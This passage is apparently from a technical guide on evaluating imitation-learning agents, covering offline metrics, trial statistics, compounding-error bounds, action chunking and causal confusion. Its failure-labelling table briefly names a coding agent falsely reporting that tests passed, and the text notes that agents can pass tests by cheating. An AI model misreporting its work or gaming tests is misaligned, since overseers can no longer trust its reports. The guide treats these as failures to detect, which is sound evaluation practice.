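Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, found the same problem when choosing between *checkpoints*, the copies of a network saved at intervals during training. They ran each checkpoint 50 times in simulation. When the task was to place a square nut on a rod, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of attempts, and the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. When the task was to pass a hammer between two robot arms, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. The best checkpoints' scores are inflated because each is the highest of many noisy scores, but not by nearly enough to explain these gaps.

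Among current robot policies too, the one that best matches the demonstrator's movements can fail at the task. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, trained four kinds of policy to put a green ball in a basket and ran them 930 times in total on a real arm. Cowling also measured each policy's *action error*, the average difference between the movements it outputs and the demonstrator's. The diffusion policy had the lowest action error, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts and never moved the arm in 96% of them.

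This happened because each recorded demonstration began with a short wait before the operator moved, so the policy could learn that an arm at rest should stay at rest. The held-out recordings began the same way, so staying still counted as correct there, and none showed an arm that failed to start. When Cowling cut the waits from the training data, success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, though the scores on held-out demonstrations got slightly worse.

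Language-model agents can also improve while their validation loss rises. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Palmeira Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for up to 50 passes through its demonstrations. The validation loss stopped falling within the first few passes and then rose, but success on household tasks often kept improving.

One possible reason is that log loss heavily penalises confident mistakes, while an agent that always takes its most likely action only needs to give the right action the highest probability. Suppose a model chooses between two actions. Early in training, it gives the right one a probability of 0.6 in six decisions out of ten and 0.45 in the other four. Its average loss is 0.63, and it chooses correctly six times. Later, it gives the right action a probability of 0.99 in nine decisions and 0.0001 in the tenth. Its average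 loss has risen to 0.93, but it now chooses correctly nine times.

For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the loss measures how well the network removes noise from a movement, not how good the final movement is. Cowling found that these policies' validation loss rose two- to five-fold during training while their action error held steady or fell. Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended each of those runs a tenth of the way through.

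Action error is therefore the better offline measure for robots, though findings differ on how reliable it is. *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation* (Allshire, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that action error predicted real-world success across network designs and batch sizes, while validation loss did not. *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity* (2026) also found almost no correlation (0.08) between a policy's best validation loss and its success at inserting an object it had picked up. Allshire, Singh and colleagues use action error for small design decisions, but warn that it cannot show how a policy fails. In Cowling's experiment, action error predicted success no better than the number of training demonstrations did, and it did not identify which of several policies trained on the same demonstrations would work best.

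Offline measures are still useful for detecting broken training runs, and action error is also useful for deciding when to stop training. The choice between finished agents should depend on rollouts.

### A ladder of tests

A success rate applies only to the kind of situation in the test. It helps to run several sets of tests, each less familiar than the last:

| What is new | Coding agent | Robot that puts a ball in a basket |
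|---|---|---|
| Instances of known tasks | Another bug in a familiar project | The ball in another position |
| Wordings or appearances | A vague complaint instead of an error message | Dimmer light |
| Tools or action names | An edit command with a new name and a different order of arguments | A different gripper |
| Environments | A project with an unfamiliar build system | Another room, table and camera position |

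Two agents can perform about equally well in familiar conditions and very differently in new ones. Codevilla and colleagues tested their networks on 25 trips per town. One network, trained without any measures against overfitting, completed 92% of trips in the town where it had trained and 8% in a new town with different weather. Another, trained on randomly altered images with parts of the network randomly switched off, completed 88% and 36%, so the two differed by only one trip in the familiar town.

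Because the town and the weather changed together, that test can't show which of them caused the drop. Changing one thing at a time is more informative. Cowling's main tests took place in dimmer light than the recordings. In brighter light, the same diffusion policies started moving in 16 of 50 attempts, up from 2 of 50, so the dim light was partly responsible for the failure to start. Controlled changes like this can also reveal that an agent has learned the wrong cue.

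### ALFWorld's "unseen" tasks

A test set can be more similar to the training data than its name suggests. ALFWorld is a widely used simulated household in which an agent types commands to find, clean, heat and move objects. It has six kinds of task, and its official "unseen" test set consists of new tasks of the same six kinds, so it is one of the weaker tests of how an agent handles unfamiliar situations.

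Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B on demonstrations of all six kinds of task, and it solved 94.1% of the "unseen" tasks, compared with 89.6% for the scripted expert. They then trained four models on only three kinds, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, leaving out the three that involved heating an object, cooling one, or moving two.

| Model | New tasks of the three trained kinds | Other three kinds | Other three kinds, before training |
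|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6% | 23.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3% | 21.3% | 23.0% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6% | 1.6% | 0.0% |

These models can solve most tasks of the other three kinds if they train on them. The "unseen" set has 134 tasks, and 61 are of those kinds. The Qwen 2.5-7B model that trained on all six kinds failed only about eight tasks in the whole set, so it solved at least about 87% of the 61. The version that trained on three kinds solved 21.3% of them.

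The last column shows that, despite the drop, Ministral and the long-context Qwen model learned something from the three trained kinds that helped with the others. Qwen 2.5-7B gained nothing, but its high starting score may be misleading because Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues suspect that its pretraining included ALFWorld tasks or close variants. At every level of the ladder, it is worth running the untrained model to see what training added and, where possible, the teacher to see how hard the tasks are.

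### How many trials

Suppose an agent succeeds in 16 of 20 trials. The observed rate is 80%, but an agent with a somewhat higher or lower true rate could easily have produced the same result. The *Wilson interval* gives a range of plausible true rates. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) states the formula, in which p is the observed rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

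With p = 0.8 and n = 20, this gives 0.752 ± 0.168, or about 58% to 92%. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to 71% to 87%. According to *Physical AI*, even 20 successes in 20 trials put the lower limit at 83.2%, so the agent may still fail as often as one time in six.

Comparing two agents takes many more trials. A common standard is a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, with average p̄, the number of trials for each agent is approximately

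n = [1.96 · √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 · √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

For success rates of 80% and 85%, the two terms in the brackets are 1.053 and 0.451. Squaring their sum gives 2.264, and dividing by 0.0025 gives about 906 trials per agent. Telling 80% from 90% takes only 199 trials per agent. With 20 trials each, the 80% agent would score higher than the 85% agent about a quarter of the time. *RoboLab* (2026) recommends at least 100 trials per task for differences smaller than ten points, but 100 is far too few to reliably detect a five-point difference on a single task.

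Developers can reduce the number of trials needed by starting both agents from the same situations and comparing them pair by pair. They can also use a *sequential test*, which checks the results as they arrive, adjusts for the repeated checking, and stops once the evidence is strong enough. *Physical AI* cites one that needs up to 32% fewer trials. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) combines sequential testing with graded scores, which record how far each attempt got. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) cites a difference that takes 80 trials to establish from success or failure alone and 18 with graded scores. But partial progress may be worth little to a user. Allshire and colleagues' best policy for turning mugs upright averaged 35% progress but finished the task in 2% of trials.

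These formulas assume independent trials, and repeated attempts at one task are not independent evidence about other tasks. *LEAF* (2026), a test of language models that control robots, reran models on tasks they had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 got the same result in 90% of paired runs, and Sonnet 5.5 in 72%. Repeating a task shows whether a failure is consistent, but one attempt at each of 200 tasks is much better evidence about unfamiliar tasks than 200 attempts at 20 tasks. For a claim about unfamiliar objects, *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* recommends counting the objects instead of the rollouts.

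Choosing the best of several agents also inflates its score. If ten checkpoints all have a true success rate of 80%, there is a 51% chance that at least one will succeed in 19 or more of 20 trials. Developers should therefore test the chosen agent again on new tasks before reporting its success rate.

### Recording and classifying failures

For each run, developers should save the starting situation, the exact version of the agent and its settings, everything the agent received as input, every action, and the final result. With a robot, they also need video. They can then replay a failure and ask the teacher what it would have done at each point, which can show where the agent began to depart from the teacher's behavior.

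Cowling gave each rollout one label: success, never started, never found the ball, failed to grip it, or another failure. Checking the labels against the camera recordings led to corrections in 27 of 1,340 cases. After training on 200 demonstrations, a policy called SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of attempts and another, π0.5, in 73%. But according to the labels, SmolVLA started moving in only 21 of 40 attempts. It succeeded in 15 of those 21, or 71%, which is about as good as π0.5, so its failure to start was the obvious thing to fix.

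For a language-model agent, a practical approach is to label each failed run by the first mistake from which it did not recover. For a coding agent, the labels might be:

| First unrecovered mistake | Example | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid action | A malformed tool call | Whether the training format matches the format in use |
| Wrong diagnosis | Edits a file unrelated to the bug | Whether the demonstrations cover similar projects |
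| Right diagnosis, wrong action | Finds the fault but breaks another feature | Whether the demonstrated fixes were sound |
| No recovery | Repeats a command that keeps failing | How many demonstrations include a recovery |
| Wrong stopping point | Stops before running the tests | Whether the end-of-turn marker counted towards the loss |
| False report | Says the tests passed without running them | Whether the filters let similar claims through |

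Network faults and broken test tasks need a separate label, and developers should set the rule for excluding them before seeing the results. They should also read some successful runs, since an agent can pass a test by cheating or guessing. If two people label the same sample of runs and often disagree, the categories need clearer definitions.

### When an agent is ready

Whether an agent is ready depends on the job, so developers should write down the required success rate and the unacceptable failures before testing. The test tasks should resemble the work the agent will do, including its unusual cases. An agent that anybody can install needs to pass the most demanding tests, but one that will only fix bugs in one company's projects may not.

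An agent may score just above the required success rate by luck, so the lower end of the confidence interval should meet the requirement. If the requirement is 80% and the agent succeeds in 85% of trials, it takes about 246 trials for the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval to reach 80%. The agent should also meet the requirement on each important type of task, because it can have a high average and still fail nearly every time on one type.

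Rare, serious failures need a separate limit. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without deleting anything it shouldn't, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of such deletions is still about 1%. Lowering that limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without such a deletion. When that many runs are impractical, developers can restrict what the agent can do, for instance by giving it a copy of the project to work on and requiring a person to approve each change. The test results then only need to justify using the agent under those restrictions.

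## How small errors compound over a long task

ALVINN, an early neural network for driving, shows how good demonstrations can leave an agent unprepared. The network in *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1988) took images from a camera and a laser range finder and output the direction to steer. It learned from simulated pictures of roads. A later version, described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, learned to drive a modified van in under five minutes by watching a human driver.

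A competent driver stays near the middle of the lane, so a five-minute recording has many examples of staying in the lane and almost none of getting back to it. If a network trained on this recording steers slightly too far left, the van drifts, and the camera shows the road from an angle that the recording barely covers. The network's next choice is then less reliable, which can carry the van further off course. A simulator can draw the road from any position, so its designers can include views from the edge of the lane, but a human driver would have to keep swerving to provide them.

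### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) proved that the performance lost to such errors can grow with the square of the task's length.

Suppose a task has T steps, the teacher always takes the same action in the same state, and every step that goes wrong costs one unit. On the teacher's states, the learner takes a wrong action at step t with probability εₜ, and the average of these probabilities is ε. Until its first error, the learner has done exactly what the teacher would have done, so it is still in states that the teacher reaches. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most εₜ. After that, the demonstrations may offer no guidance, and in the worst case the learner loses step t and every later one, which makes T − t + 1 steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

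expected steps lost ≤ Σ εₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ εₜ = εT²

One factor of T comes from the number of chances to make an error, and the other from the number of steps an error can ruin.

If errors are equally likely at every step, the first sum is εT(T + 1)/2, or about half the bound. The loss reaches the full εT² when the errors come at the start. This can happen with just three states: a starting junction, the right road, and a wrong road with no exit. Suppose a learner takes the wrong road in 10% of attempts and makes no other mistake. Over 100 steps, its average error rate is 0.1%, but it loses all 100 steps in one attempt out of ten. The average loss is therefore 10 steps, which equals εT².

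The next table uses the same 0.1% error rate, spread evenly over the task. The last three columns show the average number of steps lost, depending on how long an error takes to fix.

| Steps in the task | Attempts with at least one error | No way back | Ten steps to recover | One step per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.9 | about 1 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 18.1% | 18.8 | about 2 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 368 | about 10 | 1.0 |

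If the learner cannot recover from a mistake, lengthening the task from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the loss. The growth slows on very long tasks because the learner cannot lose more steps than the task contains. If recovery takes a fixed number of steps, doubling the task's length only doubles the loss.

The second column matters more for a coding agent that is graded once, pass or fail, at the end. If any error is fatal, the failure rate is 9.5% at 100 steps and 18.1% at 200, so at first it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

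### Recoverability

*Recoverability* (μ) is the most reward an agent can lose through one wrong action if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) defines it as the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the reward that follows the teacher's action and the reward that follows the action taken instead. If a coding agent overwrites a file that is under version control, the teacher can restore it in a turn or two, so μ is small. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, μ may be as large as the reward for the whole task.

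The definition of μ assumes that the teacher recovers from the error, but in use the learner has to recover alone. If the demonstrations never show the teacher restoring a file, an error that the teacher could fix in one turn can make the learner fail the rest of the task. This is why the classical bound for behaviour cloning stays quadratic in T even when μ is small. DAgger, which collects the teacher's actions in states the learner reached, has a bound proportional to μT.

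### The result for log loss

The classical bound takes the learner's error rate as given and asks what happens as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead take the number of demonstrations, n, as given. For a deterministic teacher, they prove that a learner trained with log loss satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

reward lost ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and R is the maximum reward for one attempt. The formula does not include the task's length, T. If an attempt earns a single reward of 1 for success, then R = 1, and a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If every step can earn a reward of 1, then R = T, and the loss grows in proportion to T. The standard earlier analysis had an extra factor of T in both cases.

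For example, with a million possible policies, 2,000 demonstrations, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, the learner's success rate is at most seven percentage points below the teacher's, whether the task has 100 steps or 1,000. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies, so the formula is more useful for showing how the loss changes with length than for predicting its size.

The proof is based on the number of attempts that contain any disagreement, rather than the number of wrong steps. Until the learner and teacher first disagree, they are in the same states. So the chance that they disagree at least once in an attempt is the same whether the teacher or the learner is acting, which removes distribution shift from the calculation. An attempt loses at most R if it contains a disagreement, and nothing otherwise.

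Log loss suits counting errors by whole trajectory because it adds up across steps as it does across tokens, so minimising it fits complete trajectories. With n demonstrated trajectories, the chance that the learned policy disagrees with the demonstrator at any step falls to roughly log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from. This bound doesn't depend on the length of the trajectories.

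### Why both results are true

A learner that errs at a rate of ε per step can lose on the order of εT² steps over a task of T steps. This loss grows quadratically with T if ε stays fixed as tasks get longer, but ε does not stay fixed in this way when the learner is trained on a fixed number of full-length demonstrations.

Suppose that training on 100-step demonstrations leaves an error rate of 0.1% at every step, so that 9.5% of attempts contain an error. The same number of 200-step demonstrations contains twice as many decisions, all made by the same policy. If the share of attempts with an error stays at 9.5%, as the new bound suggests, the error rate per step must halve to 0.05%. If the learner cannot recover from an error, it then loses an average of 9.7 steps out of 200, twice the 4.9 it lost out of 100. At the old error rate, it would have lost 18.8.

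The error rate per step does not always fall as tasks get longer. If one task in 1,000 is of a kind that no demonstration showed, and the learner gets every step of it wrong, the learner's average error rate is 0.1% at any length. Because all of the errors fall in the same attempts, the learner loses an average of 0.1 steps on a 100-step task and 0.2 on a 200-step task, so the loss is again proportional to length.

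This reconciliation depends on demonstrations that are as long as the tasks the agent will face. If developers train on 100-step tasks and then use the agent on 200-step tasks, its error rate will be no lower, and the loss of 18.8 steps applies.

### Where quadratic dependence remains

The result's two main assumptions are that the learner's set of possible policies includes the teacher's and that the learner uses the same parameters at every step. Practically all neural-network agents share parameters this way, so experience at one step improves the learner's policy at the others. If each step had a separate policy, longer demonstrations would not give any of those policies more data.

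If the teacher varies its actions, the learner also needs more data, because it has to estimate probabilities. The next table, based on Foster and colleagues' bounds, shows how the number of demonstrations must grow with T to keep the total loss below a fixed amount.

| | One reward for the whole task | A reward at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic teacher, shared parameters | No growth | T |
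| Deterministic teacher, separate policy for each step | T | T² |
| Varying teacher, shared parameters | No growth | T² |

The last row matters for language models because a teacher that samples its actions at ordinary temperature is a varying teacher. In general, no method can improve on the T² requirement for such teachers, even if the learner can question the teacher during training. The requirement falls to T if no single action can change the outcome by more than a fixed amount.

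The assumption that the learner can represent the teacher is harder to defend. A small model copying a much larger one may be unable to match it, and a robot may lack information that its operator had. If even the best available policy disagrees with the teacher at a fraction ε of steps, more data cannot lower that fraction, and the loss can again be on the order of εT² when every step earns a reward. Foster and colleagues avoid the extra factor of T in their bound by measuring the mismatch over whole trajectories, but if there is a small mismatch at every step, that measure usually grows with the length of the trajectory.

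They also prove that, under their assumptions, asking the teacher for labels in the learner's states cannot in general improve how error grows with the length of the task, though it can help in other ways. In one two-step task they construct, the teacher's first action follows a very complicated rule, but a simple second action makes up for any mistake in the first. A learner with only recordings has to master the complicated rule, while one that can ask the teacher what to do after a mistake needs to learn only the simple correction. They expect such labels to be useful in practice, but consider existing theory too coarse to show when.

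### Walker2d, Atari and two harder tests

To test the prediction, Foster and colleagues trained learners on tasks whose length they could change without making each step harder. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks by moving its joints. In the Atari game BeamRider, the player shoots at enemies. The teachers were networks trained with other researchers' standard RL software. Each learner started from random weights but had the same design as its teacher, which ensured that it could represent the teacher's behavior. Foster and colleagues rescaled the rewards so that the teacher's average total was at most 1 at every length.

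In Walker2d, the gap between learner and teacher hardly changed as the task grew from 50 to 500 steps. In BeamRider, the gap shrank somewhat as the task grew longer. A likely reason is that the same number of demonstrations contains more decisions to learn from when each one is longer.

Two other tests gave less favourable results. In one, a small language model had to close nested brackets in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, it did worse as the sequences got longer. In the other, a car had to avoid obstacles on a grid, and it did slightly worse over longer distances. The experimenters attribute both declines to the teacher's policy becoming more complicated as the tasks get longer, which also raises the learning difficulty in their bound. They measured complexity roughly, by multiplying together the sizes of the teacher's weight matrices. The product grew a great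 deal with length for the brackets and only a little for the car.

The experiments show that length alone need not hurt an agent, but most long tasks in practice are more like the bracket task than the walking task, because they also get more complex as they get longer. A coding job that takes 200 turns usually involves more files, more dependencies and more kinds of decision than one that takes 20.

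### Exponential growth in continuous control

A coding agent can choose exactly the same command as its teacher, but a robot that outputs continuous movements almost never matches its teacher exactly. If the teacher turns a joint by 12.30° and the learner turns it by 12.31°, the proof for log loss counts a disagreement, and this will happen at practically every step. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that even a learner that sees noise-free examples and gets within 1/n of a smooth function everywhere may match the function exactly almost nowhere. For robots, the important question is therefore whether small deviations shrink or grow.

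Suppose each step adds an error of 0.01 mm and multiplies the existing deviation by a constant. If the constant is 0.9, the deviation levels off at 0.1 mm. If it is 1.05, the deviation reaches 26 mm after 100 steps and about 3.5 metres after 200. This growth is exponential, so it eventually exceeds any quadratic.

This could happen to a robot balancing a pole, because deviations grow by themselves. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that it can also happen in *stable* systems, where the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when the system is left alone and when the teacher controls it.

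Their construction uses two systems, each with its own teacher. The learner does not know which system it is in. The state has two coordinates, and the demonstrations that could distinguish the systems vary only in the second, where the two look identical. After a small error, the learner finds itself displaced in the first coordinate and has to respond with some multiple a of the displacement. With one choice of their parameter, the displacement after each step is multiplied by

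- 1.4 + a in one system
- −0.9 + a in the other

The displacement shrinks only if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. That requires a to be below −0.4 in the first system and above −0.1 in the second, so no response works for both. The best compromise, −0.25, gives multipliers of 1.15 and −1.15, and after 50 steps an error has grown more than a thousandfold.

Both systems are stable on their own, so doing nothing would have been safe. But copying the teacher in the second coordinate cancels an interaction between the coordinates that kept the system stable. The learner therefore has to choose between imitating the demonstrations and preserving stability.

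The theorem applies to every method that learns from the demonstrations alone, including reinforcement learning on recorded data, as long as the resulting policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds the same randomness, if any, in every state. If the system is unstable without the teacher, the worst-case error can double at every step, up to a limit, for any method that uses only the teacher's ordinary demonstrations, even if the policy does not meet these conditions.

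In a simulation of the stable construction, the policy's performance got worse during training while its validation loss improved. Random movements produced larger errors at first, but the system damped those errors, so random movements ended up doing better than every learned policy in the main comparison. Diffusion policies did better than ordinary behaviour cloning.

These are deliberately constructed worst cases. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. The theorem shows that, even in a system that looks safe, there is no general guarantee that a robot with a low error on its demonstrations will stay close to its teacher.

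### Executing actions in chunks

*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two remedies that don't require the teacher to respond to the learner's mistakes. One is to carry out actions in chunks, as many robot policies already do. In a stable system, this gives a deviation time to die away before the learner can react badly to it.

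Suppose that a system left alone keeps 90% of any deviation at each step. The learner mistakenly pushes in the direction of the deviation, by 15% of its size, so a learner that reacts at every step makes the deviation grow by 5% each time. The learner believes the system keeps only 70%, and therefore expects the deviation to shrink to 85% under its control. If it plans a chunk of actions on that basis, it plans smaller and smaller pushes. Starting from a deviation of 1 mm, the results after 48 steps are:

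| Actions carried out before looking again | Deviation after 48 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4 mm |
| 4 | 2.0 mm |
| 8 | 0.55 mm |
| 16 | 0.14 mm |

The learner's model of the system is equally wrong in every row. Chunks of four actions are too short to stop the error from growing, but chunks of eight are long enough. Zhang and colleagues prove that a similar threshold exists for stable systems generally, provided that the learner's policy would be stable if its model of the system were correct. Above the threshold, the error in use is at most a constant times the error on demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on task length. The threshold grows only logarithmically with the system's constants, so fairly short chunks can be enough.

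The benefit of chunking comes from carrying out several actions before predicting again. A policy that predicts 16 actions but performs only the first still reacts at every step. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this on the insertion task Tool-Hang. They trained policies to predict different numbers of actions and varied how many each policy carried out. Carrying out slightly longer chunks raised success substantially, while the number of actions predicted had much less effect. The teacher was deterministic and the learner saw the full state, so conflicting demonstrations and missing information cannot explain the gain.

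Chunking can also worsen performance. In Tool-Hang, the policy outputs target positions for the robot's hand, and a fast low-level controller moves the hand towards them, so the system the policy controls is stable. HalfCheetah, a simulated running animal, has no such controller, and performance collapsed when the policy carried out each chunk without using new observations. Developers should therefore check what the policy's outputs control before choosing longer chunks.

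### Adding noise while the teacher acts

When the system is not stable by itself, the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues' second remedy is to disturb the teacher slightly during recording. With ALVINN, for example, a motor could have nudged the steering wheel at random, so that the van drifted a little from the middle of the lane and the recording showed the driver bringing it back.

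The recording must keep the teacher's intended action, without the noise. If the driver steers straight and the motor adds two degrees to the right, the label is still straight ahead. The useful example comes a moment later, when the driver sees the new position and steers left. In HalfCheetah, at a noise level where training on the intended actions improved performance, training on the noisy ones was catastrophic.

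It also helps to record some demonstrations without added noise. Noise shifts the average path, so a learner trained only on noisy demonstrations can stay slightly off the normal path however much data it has. When half of the demonstrations are noisy and half are clean, the proven bound on the learner's error when it acts on its own grows in proportion to the task length T instead of exponentially. This result requires smooth dynamics and a teacher that can recover from small disturbances.

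Simple random noise is enough because the system amplifies some disturbances more than others. The noise moves the teacher furthest in the directions in which a learner's errors would grow fastest, so the recordings contain the most corrections where the learner needs them most. Simchowitz and colleagues reach the related conclusion that ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential error growth if the teacher's own states are spread out enough.

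On HalfCheetah and a simulated humanoid, adding noise worked about as well as methods that repeatedly run the learner and collect more data, including DAgger. Larger disturbances helped, as long as the teacher could tolerate them. That limit may be low on real hardware. Zhang and colleagues caution that random noise may be unsuitable for very dexterous tasks, where a small jolt can make a robot drop what it is holding.

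### Drift in coding agents

For language-model agents, the state is the whole history, so drift can't be measured as a single distance in millimetres. Lauffer and colleagues measured it with an *embedding model*, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the teacher, with two learners of 7 and 32 billion parameters trained on its coding trajectories. They chose ten tasks at random, ran each model 50 times, and embedded the history at every turn as a list of 4,096 numbers.

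At each turn, they compared groups of ten histories from the learner with groups of ten from the teacher, using the *Fréchet distance*, which reflects both the average and the spread of each group. When each history is represented by a single number, the distance is the squared difference between the groups' averages plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. They also compared groups of the teacher's own runs with one another to see how much distance ordinary variation produces.

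The distance between learner and teacher dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until about turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between groups of the teacher's own runs stayed very low. So even after training on the teacher's trajectories, the learners ended up with histories that the teacher rarely produces, especially late in the task.

This is good evidence of distribution shift, but weaker evidence that errors compound. An early difference stays in the history, so the distance can remain large even if the learner makes no further mistakes. Some of the difference may be harmless, such as another way of searching the code. The set of runs also changes over time, because quick successes end early and leave the longer attempts, which have more problems. Ten tasks are too few to show whether the turning points at 10 and 30 are typical.

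Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Backtracking When It Strays*, found a similar pattern in mathematical reasoning, where the problem is called *exposure bias*. They compared a 4-billion-parameter learner's next-token predictions on text it had written with its predictions on text its teacher had written. The difference grew as the text got longer. But the teacher's predictions on the two kinds of text also diverged more with length, so growing divergence alone does not show that the learner is making more mistakes.

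Loops are a clearer sign of compounding, because each repeated command adds another example of repetition to the history that the agent reads next. Lauffer and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify the failures of another 32-billion-parameter learner. Of the failures that ended without a submitted fix, GPT-5 attributed 58% to the agent getting stuck in a loop.

Developers can look for compounding in their own agents by comparing success rates at different task lengths. If an agent solves 90% of 20-turn tasks, and every turn carries the same independent risk of a fatal error, it should solve about 59% of 100-turn tasks. If it solves far fewer, the later turns are riskier, either because the agent has drifted or because longer tasks are harder. To tell these apart, developers can ask the teacher what it would do at early and late turns of the agent's runs, and measure how often the agent chooses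 differently. They can then measure disagreement at the same turns of the teacher's own runs. If disagreement rises only in the agent's runs, the difficulty of the tasks is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

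## Learning the wrong cue from correct examples

A learner can reproduce every demonstrated action and still have the wrong rule. Demonstrations record what the teacher did and what was visible at the time, but not which of those things made the teacher act. If the real cause nearly always appears together with something else, either one predicts the action, and training with log loss does little to favor the real cause.

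*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration. A car has a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. One network is trained on images of the road and the dashboard, and another on the same images with the dashboard covered. The light is on in almost every image where the driver is braking, so the first network can predict braking from the light alone. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light stays off until something else applies the brake. The second network has to rely on the pedestrian as its cue, and it drives well. Researchers call this problem, where extra information makes the policy worse, *causal confusion*.

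### Experiments with an added cue

De Haan and colleagues tested the effect by adding the teacher's previous action to the learner's input. They used MountainCar, in which a car rocks back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and three Atari games, where the action appeared as a symbol on the screen. For comparison, they trained other learners with the same network design and demonstrations but without this cue.

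Learners with and without the cue had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. In Pong, the learner with the cue had the lower validation loss but scored worse when it played. As the number of demonstrations grew, learners without the cue approached the teacher's score, while learners with it needed many more demonstrations to catch up or never did.

The cue need not be artificial. De Haan and colleagues also cite another team's experiment with simulated cars in the video game Grand Theft Auto V, where the extra information was the car's own recent path:

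| | With recent path | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

The number of collisions varied a lot, so the last row is weaker evidence than the others.

### Copying the previous action

A car's recent path shows what the driver has just been doing, which is usually what the driver does next. If a driver switches between driving and braking in two of every 100 decisions, a policy that always repeats the last action agrees with the driver 98% of the time. A policy that looks for obstacles but misreads 5% of the images agrees only 95% of the time. The repeating policy scores higher on recorded data, but it gets both switches wrong, and those are the decisions that matter most. When it controls the car, it keeps repeating its own last action, so a car that starts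 from a standstill never moves.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Leaving the previous action out of the input may not prevent it, because a learner that sees several images in a row can often infer the action from how the scene moved. Speed can have the same effect, since a stopped car in the recordings usually stays stopped. Similarly, Cowling's robot arm learned from recorded waits to stay at rest.

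### The rival explanation

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) argue in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* that most of these failures have nothing to do with causal inference. A true *confounder* is a hidden common cause, but in the experiments above the learner could see everything relevant. In the brake-light example, the light is still off when the driver starts to brake and still on when the driver stops braking. Those images contradict the rule "brake when the light is on". With enough of them, and a network that can represent the teacher's policy, ordinary behaviour cloning would find the right rule.

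On this account, the learner relies on the light because the informative images are rare or because the network is poor at recognising pedestrians. Feedback then makes the problem worse. If the policy brakes once by mistake, the braking appears in its next input, so it brakes again. This is an especially severe form of the distribution shift described in earlier sections.

Spencer and colleagues trained learners on 25 demonstrations per task, with careful optimisation. In MountainCar, the teacher scored −99.6, a learner that didn't see the previous action scored −107.8, and one that did scored −105.4, so this cue did no harm. In HalfCheetah it made little difference, with scores of 4,388 without it and 4,338 with it. In Walker2d the score fell from 5,349 without the cue to 4,451 with it, but the results varied too much to show that the cue was harmful. They list no scores for the Atari games,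 where the learner had to find the cue in an image.

Flipping the brake light while leaving the road unchanged shows whether a policy relies on the light, but that reliance is expected under both explanations, so the test can't distinguish them. A better test is to leave the light visible, use a larger network, and keep adding demonstrations in which the light is on with no pedestrian present or off with one present. If the learner comes to match the teacher, it lacked data or capacity, as Spencer and colleagues say. If its performance levels off well below the teacher's however much data it gets, the teacher is probably using something the learner can't see. Spencer and colleagues accept that a hidden cause would produce poor performance even with unlimited data.

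Their account fits the MountainCar results better and explains why some of the learners with the cue eventually caught up. But the problem is just as serious for a team with a fixed set of recordings.

### Teachers who can see more

Hidden causes are common when the teacher is a model, because developers often give it extra information to get better demonstrations. Suppose a bug is equally likely to be in file A or file B, and a log shows which. The teacher has seen the solution, so it edits the right file without opening the log. The learner sees identical bug reports followed by an edit to A half the time and to B the other half. It can imitate the teacher best by choosing each file with a probability of 0.5. It therefore edits the wrong file in half its attempts, although it could have found the right one by reading the log.

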